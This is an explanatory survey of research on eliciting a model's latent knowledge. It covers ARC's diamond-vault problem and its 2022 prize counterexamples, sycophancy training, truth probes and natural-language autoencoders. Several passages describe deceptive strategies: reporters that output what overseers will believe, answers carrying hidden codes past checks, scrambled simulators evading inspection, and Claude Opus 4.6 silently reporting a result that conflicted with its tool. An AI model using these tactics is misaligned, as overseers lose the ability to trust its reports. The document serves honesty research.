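**Computing time.** To answer even one question, a human simulator has to carry out inference in the owner's network, while a direct translator can look up the result of inference that the predictor has already done. But the lookup also takes time. If the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables, almost any human question may involve a great many of them. The owner's inference might also be easy on the nights in the training set. Some problems, such as decoding an encrypted message, would make it very hard, but they would probably be too hard for the direct translator as well. Christiano and colleagues regard this counterexample as weaker than the others. They don't have a set of training questions that are hard for a simulator and easy for a translator, but they can't rule one out.

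**Late variables.** The predicted video is the last thing the predictor computes. A human simulator needs it, whereas a direct translator could stop at the variables for the diamond itself. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond, and the screen tears long after the thief has gone. The direct translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator has to wait for the tear, because the owner's opinion depends on it. So the penalty charges a reporter for all the computing the predictor had to do before it reached the variables that the reporter reads. (It also has to charge for the reporter's own computing, or the reporter could take the raw inputs and work everything out again.)

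In other cases, what people will believe is determined before the truth is. For example, a thief might make the camera show a safe diamond forever and only then decide whether to steal it. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, the owner will certainly believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that the owner will think so can answer sooner than an honest one, but its answer will be false if the thief steals the diamond.

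**Working with many predictors.** A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor. For example, it might test whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would be meaningless in any other network. A human simulator needs only the video, so it gives sensible answers with any predictor that produces one. That suggests penalising reporters that work with many predictors. The counterexample is a human simulator that first spot-checks whether it is attached to the intended predictor, and answers nonsense if it isn't. Such a reporter has to memorise the predictor, which takes only a short program if the predictor has a short description. A low-level model of physics could have a vast number of variables but only a few laws, so memorising it would take a much shorter program than translating it. Christiano and colleagues note as a weakness of this counterexample that a good predictor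 must also represent how things start out, including what people are like, and that has no short description. They doubt that this rescues the penalty but consider the question open.

A human simulator constructs its story separately for each night, so its answers may look inconsistent when someone compares many nights. In Christiano and colleagues' example, a thief will take the diamond unless the vault prevents it. On average, the vault succeeds 1% of the time and fakes the picture 1% of the time. Some plans repeatedly access a particular memory location. The predictor has learned that this raises the chance of a faked picture to 49%, but the owner sees nothing special in it.

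With these plans, the predicted video shows a diamond about half the time. An owner who sees the diamond would think a rescue and a fake equally likely, but would hardly ever think both had happened, since either is enough to explain the picture. So the human simulator reports a rescue on about 25% of nights, a fake on about 25%, and both on less than 1%. If the two were unrelated, it would report both on about 6% of nights. The direct translator reports a rescue on 1% of nights, a fake on 49%, and both on about 0.5%, as expected for unrelated events. A penalty for reporting both less often than chance would predict would therefore favour the direct translator.

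A bad reporter can work out which patterns people will look for and adjust its answers to remove them. It needs to know in which direction the owner's expectations are wrong, but a rough model is enough for that. If the owner's network has $N$ variables, the rough model might have $2N$ and the predictor $10^{12}N$. Running the rough model many times would still take much less computation than translating the predictor. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give the direct translator a large advantage.

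Most of these counterexamples work because translating a predictor can get harder as the predictor grows, while how hard it is to simulate a person depends on the person. A breaker can therefore usually find a counterexample by making the predictor bigger or stranger. So a penalty may work well for modest predictors and fail for larger ones, and the argument doesn't show at what size it would start to fail.

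### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited the public to play the builder. According to *ELK prize results*, the Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample the Center had already listed. The Center then found a new counterexample for each family of winning proposals. Its researchers were surprised that most entries explored ideas they had already considered.

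Rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's latent state, as several entrants proposed, does not rule out human simulators. The idea was that a direct translator can distinguish two worlds that produce the same video, one with the diamond and one without, while a human simulator must treat them alike. But a human simulator can use the latent state as a source of random digits. Suppose the owner would give the diamond a 70% chance of being safe after seeing a certain video. The reporter reads two digits from an irrelevant part of the latent state and answers "safe" if they form a number below 70. Its answers now vary between worlds with identical videos, but for reasons unrelated to the diamond. They still match the labels on easy nights, when the owner would be almost certain. The Center had thought of this objection before the contest, so the best proposals of this kind received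 honourable mentions.

Other entrants wanted to inspect the reporter for signs that it models people, for example by testing whether another network could predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal numbers. A human simulator would pass this inspection if its code were scrambled. Many cryptographers think any program can be rewritten so that its code reveals nothing beyond its outputs, and much cruder scrambling would be enough to pass.

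The main prize-winning families went further. (Activations are the numbers inside a network as it runs.)

| Proposal | Reason for hope | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward a reporter if its answers help another AI, for instance to guess the predictor's activations | True answers carry useful information in a simple form | The reporter hides a code in answers that people can't check |
| Require similar answers for similar latent states | A simulator's answer flips when a trick becomes just too quick for the camera | A tiny change in the latent state, like inserting the word "not", can stand for a big change in the world |
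| Let the reporter see only a few activations | A translator can do without the ones that determine the video | Fewer activations may settle what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the latent state before the reporter sees it | The compressed version might be enough for answers but not for simulating a viewer | The best compression may itself simulate people and keep only their conclusions |
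| Edit the latent state until one answer changes, then check the others | Edits to real variables should have sensible consequences | The reporter monitors one spot for edits and, on finding one, simulates a person imagining the change |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Each small update should keep an honest reporter honest | A stronger predictor may start to predict in an entirely new way, for which a simulator is the cheaper addition |

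The first of these shows how hard it is to reward a reporter for being useful to another AI. The reporter could pass information to that AI through its choice of words, so entrants restricted it to short answers that had to be consistent with one another. It could still encode information in its answers to questions that the video doesn't settle. People can easily avoid extreme cases, such as asking what is happening on the far side of the moon. But questions about tampering are harder to avoid, and the video doesn't settle those either, so the reporter could use its answers to them as part of its code.

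The last row corresponds to the view that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest, because that takes a smaller change than becoming dishonest. The Alignment Research Center describes this view as common among machine-learning researchers. The counterexample shows that the view depends on each step being small, and that a predictor can improve in larger steps. It doesn't show that the view is wrong about any actual system.

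### Is the worst case the right test?

Many machine-learning researchers told Christiano and colleagues that theory of this kind gets too little feedback and has only a loose connection to real risks. A breaker only has to describe a possible world where a method fails, so it can reject methods that would work in the real one. Real networks are messy, and may contain nothing like a tidy Bayesian network with trillions of variables. Training on easy questions might generalise to hard ones. Or people might never need to question an AI so far ahead of them, because weaker systems, whose work people can check piece by piece, could help to find a better approach first.

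Christiano and colleagues reply that a method that works at human level may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it. They also doubt that messiness helps, since it would be odd for a method to work on a messy predictor and fail on a tidy one. They concede that messiness could affect when a method starts to fail. As a caricature, a method that works on tidy networks of up to a billion parameters might work on messy ones of up to a trillion. The game is also quick, because they can reject many ideas on paper in the time it would take to build and test one.

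These are good reasons to look for worst-case failures, but a method that has one can still be useful, as Christiano and colleagues recognize. If they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and different penalties, and reject any plan for which even one reported tampering. They would trust a lone alarm because reporters that fail on new cases will probably do so by resembling human simulators, which miss tampering that people would miss. The approach needs at least one reporter that detects the tampering, and it stops working if training has rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing. Christiano and colleagues think it might well work in straightforward cases, but would almost certainly fail for large models that do their own learning or planning while they run.

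### The Center's work since then

In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that the worst-case problem has a solution, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Those estimates are now of historical interest, since the Center has turned to the more basic question of how to explain a network's behaviour from its inner workings.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Center's research programme as of 2026. People normally estimate how often a network misbehaves by running it on many inputs and counting, but this can miss a disaster that is very rare or that the model avoids when it detects a test. The Center instead wants to calculate such frequencies from the network's weights, the settings that training has adjusted. It conjectures that, for any type of network, some calculation of this kind does at least as well on average as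 sampling with the same amount of computation. It already has a method that beats sampling for one simple type of network with random weights. In the longer term, it plans to estimate how often a trained model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model to lower that estimate.

Part of the programme responds to the counterexamples of 2022. If a network's finished weights could be scrambled beyond analysis, as in the hidden simulator case, inspecting them would be hopeless, so the Center proposes to watch the training and record each new structure as it forms. But the part closest to the vault example, detecting when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, is "mostly on the back burner".

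Christiano has since returned to lead the Center. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before then, and describes the Center's work as a backup plan for that case. These odds are for a different project from the one in 2021, so they are not a revised estimate for the reporter problem.

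### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) keeps the flawed human feedback but adds to each training example a description of the evaluator who judged it, to indicate how flawed the feedback is. After training, the user describes an ideal evaluator not seen in training and hopes the model will behave as that evaluator would want. Harris and colleagues present this as a way to draw on what the model already understands about good evaluation, and they explain the gap they hope to close using the direct translator and the human simulator.

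Their clearest experiment concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. Its reward depended on a number $s$ that represents how much the evaluator likes agreement:

| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
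|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | $1$ or $s$, whichever is larger | $0$ |
| The answer is wrong | $s$ | $1$ |

During training, $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If its values were evenly spread, accepting a wrong answer earned an average reward of 1, the same as rejecting it, so the rewards did not favor the truth for a model without information about $s$. With the new method, the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. The final test paired every model with an evaluator whose suggestibility was 0%, far below anything in training. One comparison group trained without descriptions, and another trained with shuffled descriptions that no longer matched the rewards.

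| Training | False-positive rate (accepting wrong answers) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No descriptions | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages in the last row combine two very different outcomes. Harris and colleagues repeated the training nine times, changing only the random starting conditions. Six runs learned to follow the description, and three stayed sycophantic.

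The other experiment used political writing. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, each labelled with its viewpoint. They then asked for "unbiased" responses, a label the model had not seen in training. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0%, though it refused to answer far more often. Training on the biased examples without labels therefore lowered the score by about 32 points, and the labels prevented a little less than half of that drop. The judge was closely related to the model that wrote the training responses, which may have influenced its ratings, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as only a rough indication. They describe both experiments as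 small demonstrations and leave comparisons with rival methods to later work.

Some entrants in the 2022 contest had already suggested training a reporter on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter might instead extrapolate to a very careful human who can still be fooled. Labelling each judgement with its evaluator's level in the series doesn't solve this. The reporter may learn how evaluators at each level reach their judgements, and could then behave badly when asked for a level that no real evaluator has reached, such as that of an evaluator whom no trick can deceive.

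The addition experiment avoids the hardest part of the problem. Whenever $s$ was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned a higher reward than accepting it, so about half the training range already rewarded the right behaviour, and the model only had to continue a trend. In the vault, no labelled night would reward a reporter for revealing a forgery that fools every evaluator, no matter how the labels described the evaluators.

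## Reading what a model knows from its activations

The simplest kind of reporter is a probe, a small classifier that takes some of a network's activations as input and predicts the answer to one question, such as whether a statement is true. Training the probe does not change the network. Most experiments use language models, because researchers can test them on thousands of statements whose truth anyone can look up.

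A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns one list of activations into the next. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, with 4,096 activations at each position in the text. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and converts it into a probability. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the form

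$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h-\mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations after the model reads the whole statement, $\mu$ is the average $h$ over the training examples, and $w$ holds the weights. A weighted sum of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, a sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of $-2$ gives 0.12. Training adjusts $w$ until the probabilities fit the labels. Researchers call the resulting $w$ a truth direction because the probe measures how far the activations lie in that direction.

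A linear probe could act as a human simulator, reporting what the vault's owner would believe after watching a video instead of the truth. The probe is far too small to compute that belief, but the network may already have computed it, and then the probe could read it as easily as the truth. An ordinary probe also needs labels, and the owner has none for nights with a perfect forgery.

### Contrast-consistent search

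Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to train a probe without labels. They reasoned that truth obeys logical rules that few other features of a model's activations would obey. In particular, exactly one of a statement and its negation must be true.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" Each question gives a contrast pair, which consists of the question answered "Yes" ($x^+$) and the same question answered "No" ($x^-$). The model reads both, and the researchers record its activations. They then subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" example, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. Finally, they train a linear probe $p$ to minimise the average over all pairs of

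$$\underbrace{\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} \;+\; \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term is there because a probe could otherwise achieve perfect consistency by always answering 0.5. Some invented outputs for a single question show how the two terms work together:

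| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A probe that outputs "yes" for "Are cats mammals?" gets the same total as one that outputs "no". The method therefore sorts the questions into two groups but doesn't determine which group's answer is "yes".

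Burns and colleagues tried the method on six models, all very weak by today's standards, and ten sets of questions. Averaged over five of the models (the sixth had trained on most of the test material), the probe got 71.2% of the answers right. Asking the models directly got 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on labels got 83.7%. In another test, the researchers put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but when UnifiedQA was asked directly, its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues noticed that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the prefix may have confused the model rather than led it to give answers it knew were wrong.

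They had the true answers to all these questions and used them to score the probe and to decide which group meant "yes", but not to train the probe. They warn that the method needs a model that can judge the statement and does so while reading it. They did not test the method on models that lie.

### Truth or somebody's opinion

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) shows that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. Take any yes-or-no feature $g(q)$ of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Let the probe output $p(x^+) = g(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - g(q)$. The consistency term is then $[g - (1-(1-g))]^2 = 0$, and the confidence term is also zero because one of the two outputs is always 0. The paper proves a similar result for probes that are less than fully confident, using a slightly corrected loss.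 Both proofs show only that such a probe exists. A linear probe might be unable to express it, or training might never find it.

They therefore tested what training actually finds, mainly with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Besides contrast-consistent search, they tried two other methods that work without labels: principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, and a standard clustering method.

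| Change to the prompts | Result |
|---|---|
| Each film review ends with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random | Accuracy on whether the review is positive falls to 50%. The probes mostly sort the prompts by the added word |
| Each review comes with the opinion of a character called Alice, chosen at random | The probes predict Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's |
| Examples show Alice misclassifying every text about a company, because she dislikes capitalism | Almost half the runs of contrast-consistent search predict Alice's wrong answer for companies. The other methods mostly predict the right one |
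| Hard trivia questions come with an instruction to interpret them literally | Accuracy improves, although the facts are the same |

The runs in the company experiment differed only in the probe's random starting weights. Farquhar and colleagues could tell that the probes had found something other than the truth because they had the true answers in every experiment. They conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which is sometimes the truth. Contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis also agreed with each other more often than their accuracies would predict, even though principal component analysis ignores consistency, so the logic of negation seems to contribute little.

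The result about Alice's opinion is the worrying one for the vault's owner. Suppose a network represents both whether the diamond is there and whether the owner would think so. After a perfect forgery, a probe for the diamond might give "yes" a probability of 0.01 and "no" 0.99, while a probe for the owner's belief gives 0.99 and 0.01. Both probes have a loss of 0.0001. Stricter tests of consistency wouldn't separate them, because a human simulator, which reports what the owner would believe, passes those too.

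Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, since a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. They also caution that the probe in their Alice experiment may have detected only whether the last word repeated the word used for Alice's opinion, which wouldn't require the model to represent what Alice thinks.

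More recent work gives some reason to think that probes can separate what is true from what people believed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares a truth probe with one that separates claims an earlier era believed from claims it didn't. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, so a claim's score on one does little to predict its score on the other. But the paper warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a sentence is. Its probes were trained on factual statements with known labels, so they may also measure something different on plausible old errors.

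### Models trained to be wrong in one context

To test whether a probe tracks the truth even when a model's answers are wrong, researchers need a model that can answer correctly but sometimes doesn't. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of twelve datasets. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, the mistake is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so with "Bob" in the prompt the model is trained to accept $12 + 34 = 56$ and reject 46.

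Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either. On Bob's prompts, the two can differ. The most demanding test trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. In the addition dataset, a question is easy if the smaller of the two numbers is small.

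They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. On the hardest questions, a probe trained to follow Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe in the easy-to-hard test scored 0.79, so it recovered

$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53},$$

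or about three quarters of the gap.

| Probe | Trained on | Tested on | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe with labels | Alice's questions | Bob's questions | 89% |
| Best probe with labels | Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions | 75% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | All questions | Bob's hard questions | 15% |

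The last row is a serious problem for methods that don't use labels. Their main advantage is that they can train on questions nobody can answer, but here training on those questions made the probe much worse.

Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe's improvement over guessing, measured on its own training context, was at least 95% of the best at any layer. They could choose this layer without seeing any of Bob's prompts.

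They also tried a less ambitious approach, which only flags answers that the model seems to produce in an unusual way. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how much the outputs on a new question differed from that pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. A vault owner could use this kind of alarm to reject a plan without learning what had happened to the diamond.

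These results are encouraging, but Mallen and colleagues had the true answers throughout. They explain that in a subject where experts struggle, nobody could measure how well a probe did. The design also makes the task easier. Training on Alice's prompts taught the models to produce the right answers, so training encouraged them to keep computing those answers. Bob's mistakes also follow simple rules, whereas the owner's mistakes would come from watching convincing footage. The experiment shows that a probe can follow the truth when the model's output differs from it, but it doesn't test whether a probe would follow the truth or what a deceived person would believe.

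### How far a truth direction carries over

If language models had one direction for truth in general, a probe trained on simple facts might work on anything the model knows. Studies from 2026 find that this is partly right. These studies all use statements or answers that researchers had already labelled.

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on other kinds. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements but wrong on almost all negated ones. A probe would behave like this if it responded to the pairing of Paris with France, whether or not the statement contained the word "not". Probes trained the same way on the middle and later layers handled negation well. An owner who tested only plain statements would have seen no difference between those layers and layers 4 to 10.

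Truth was also harder to read when the model had to work it out. For arithmetic and for counting how many of five cities are in Germany, a readable truth direction appeared only in later layers, and probes carried over less well as the number of steps grew. Asking the model to judge whether the statement was correct changed the direction and sometimes improved the results on simple facts. A predictor might need many steps to conclude that a complicated plan loses the diamond, so the owner can't assume that a probe trained on simple burglaries would still work.

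*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) identifies the network features that contribute to a probe's score. Its truthfulness probe depended more on features that signal falsehood than on features that signal truth. It also used cues specific to the dataset, including a feature that responds to proper names and academic institutions. High accuracy on such data is therefore only partly due to what could be called knowledge of the truth.

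Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But they were barely better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Ying and colleagues labelled these lies by the model's behaviour rather than by the facts. They took the answer the model gave without the user's opinion as its real belief, and counted a later switch as a lie.

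The probes did just as badly when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that set-up, the user expects a false statement, and Ying and colleagues count a true one as the lie. Under this labelling, a probe that tracked only the facts should score close to 0, and one that tracked only the user's expectations close to 1. The probes scored 0.55, which suggests that they tracked neither cleanly.

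A single probe trained on all these kinds of examples together did well on every one, so a general direction does exist. But finding it took labelled examples of each kind of lie, and the owner has none for perfect forgeries. Also, although the activations carry this general information, the model may make little use of it when answering. When Ying and colleagues pushed the activations along the general direction, the model's answers became slightly worse, while pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them.

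### Two newer approaches

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, try to find only those features that a model does use. Their procedure has three stages:

1. **Locate.** A sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features, shows which features differ most between the question with the right answer attached and the question with wrong answers attached. The procedure also picks the layer at which copying in activations from the right-answer prompt most raises the probability of that answer.
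2. **Verify.** The procedure keeps only the features that make the right answer more probable when it strengthens them slightly.
3. **Elicit.** It adds these features to the model's activations and lets the model answer.

Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 84.7%, against 78.5% for contrast-consistent search. But the procedure takes the right answer as an input, so the result is weak evidence about hidden knowledge. If the owner entered "the diamond is safe" as the right answer, the procedure would look for features that make the model more likely to agree. At best, the accuracy shows how often researchers can push a model towards an answer they already have. The reported averages also don't match the paper's tables, which give about 83% and 74%.

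Better evidence comes from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, who ask a more modest question. They don't try to read an answer from the activations. They measure whether the activations behind an answer stay the same when someone asks the same thing in other words, in another format, with added context or in another language. Much of the change is common to all questions (everything shifts when the language does), so they estimate that common shift and remove it. Let $d$ be the remaining change, divided by the typical distance between two different facts of the same type and then summarised over the variations and the last quarter of the layers. The stability score is

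$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{1+d}.$$

It is 1 if nothing changes, and 0.5 if rewording a question moves the activations as far as switching to a different fact would.

Shi and colleagues tested 16 models on 4,411 facts and mathematics problems with known answers. When they reworded questions that one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, had answered correctly, it was right 83.8% of the time if its activations were stable and 66.3% of the time if they weren't. To check that the late layers matter, they copied activations from the original question into a reworded one. In the last quarter of the layers, this restored the right answer in 87% of cases, compared with 7% when the activations came from a different question of the same type.

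The practical gain is small. Shi and colleagues added the stability score and a related score for groups of facts to a strong method that predicts failures from the model's outputs alone. This raised the AUROC from 0.599 to 0.615 on one model and from 0.715 to 0.733 on another. The scores can be computed without the true answers, but Shi and colleagues needed those answers to show that the scores predict correctness. They also stress that a model can represent a mistake very stably. A predictor could represent the owner's belief in the footage as stably as it represents the diamond.

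### Testing without an answer key

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests make these methods look better than they are. The test data seldom contain anything more prominent than truth, they have about as many true examples as false ones, and every question has an answer that the model can find. These conditions may not hold in the vault, where the owner's beliefs may be prominent, thefts may be rare, and the predictor may not know how some plans end. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lack these advantages and tested methods that use no labels and methods that use labels only for easier questions. No method was reliable on any of the three problems.

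Adding a note that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points, while adding extra punctuation lowered it by less than five. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them more by political leaning than by truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had earlier proposed weakening such distractions in contrast-consistent search by dividing the examples into clusters and normalising each separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this method in a smaller set of experiments and found no reason to change their conclusions.

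The test for rare dangers used computer commands, some of them malicious, with 99% or 100% of the training examples safe. Only a probe trained on labelled statements comparing the sizes of numbers exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a surprising result given how little its training data had to do with malicious code, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions as about mathematics, so their confidence was little help in identifying questions with no factual answer.

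Methods that use only a model's outputs, not its activations, have similar limits. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one that searches for labels that are mutually consistent and easy for the model to predict from one another. When the "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects mentioning the sun with quality. Another task in the paper comes closer to the owner's position, because five human annotators got only 60% of the answers right. But the researchers still had the true answers and could check the model against them.

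The owner would have nothing to check the probe's output against. Canavan and colleagues warn that in such cases a method can fail without anyone noticing until the failure is catastrophic. Even a reliable probe would detect only what it was trained to detect, which is one reason researchers want plain-language descriptions of activations. A planner that used the probe's score as a reward would also have an incentive to find plans that mislead the probe.

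## Getting a model's knowledge into plain language

The vault's owner may not know what to train a probe to detect. For example, a probe for fake diamonds would miss a plan that plays stored frames to the camera. A plain-language description of what the predictor represents might include the frames even if the owner hadn't thought to look for them. Researchers have built several tools that turn activations into sentences, and they have also tried asking models about themselves.

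Either a direct translator or a human simulator could produce a fluent sentence, so telling them apart requires a case where their answers would differ.

### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Anthropic that compresses its input into a passage of English.

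The researchers run the model under study on some text and record its activations $h$ at one position, in a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They then give a copy of the model, the verbalizer, a prompt to describe $h$, with $h$ itself inserted in place of one word. The verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs. Another copy, the reconstructor, is cut off at the layer where $h$ came from. It receives only the paragraphs and outputs $\hat h$, an estimate of $h$.

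Both copies train on the squared error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$. The reconstructor learns to reduce it in the ordinary way, with $h$ as the right answer. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, so descriptions that lead to smaller errors become more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

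where $\bar h$ is the average of $h$ over many texts. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their finished autoencoders score between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't measure whether the text is true. If "the diamond is gone" and a string of gibberish lead to the same $\hat h$, they earn the same reward. The Alignment Research Center raised the same objection to similar proposals in its 2022 contest, because the reporter could hide a code in its answers. In some of Anthropic's early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving.

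The remedy was to start from readable text. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets cut off at random points and guessed what a language model must be "thinking" there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on these guesses, which brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and a penalty helped keep the text readable afterwards. To look for a hidden code, they paraphrased the finished explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so it relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers still expect enough training to produce a code eventually.

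### Starting from false statements

Readable text can be false, and Claude made its guesses by reading the snippets, without looking inside the model. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much those guesses matter, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. One autoencoder started from Claude's ordinary guesses, and another from guesses Claude had deliberately made false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of the resulting claims plausibly described the text.

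| Starting guesses | FVE at the start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

(The start is when the main training began.) The second autoencoder rebuilt the activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training also made the ordinary autoencoder's claims less plausible, but it did remove useless material. When every guess ended with a call to destroy Carthage, training removed that sentence within 100 steps.

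A few true details may account for most of the reconstruction. Claude nearly always quoted the snippet's last word correctly, even when everything else was false, and an autoencoder that started from only the paragraph about that word reached an FVE of 0.67. Another possibility is that the false claims varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn to decode. The claims would then be a code in readable English, which paraphrasing might not expose.

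The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own set-up. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 is much more accurate, but still unreliable about details. Of its claims about a text's theme, 64% are plausible, compared with 28% for claims about particular people or things and 24% for finer details. Its descriptions are more accurate than those of the small autoencoders even though it reconstructs less well, with an FVE of only 0.61. A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is true.

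Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some partial checks on whether a claim is true. A claim that recurs at several neighbouring positions is more likely to be true, and deleting a true claim usually hurts the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But they could only establish this for claims about the text itself, which anyone can check, and they assume it also holds for claims about what the model believes.

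### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one such transcript, the explanations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue in the prompt. A reader would hardly have guessed Russian that early, so the explanations probably reflected something in the activations that the text didn't show. They led the researchers to faulty training examples, which paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

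In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. A separate technique that traces which features influence an output supported this.

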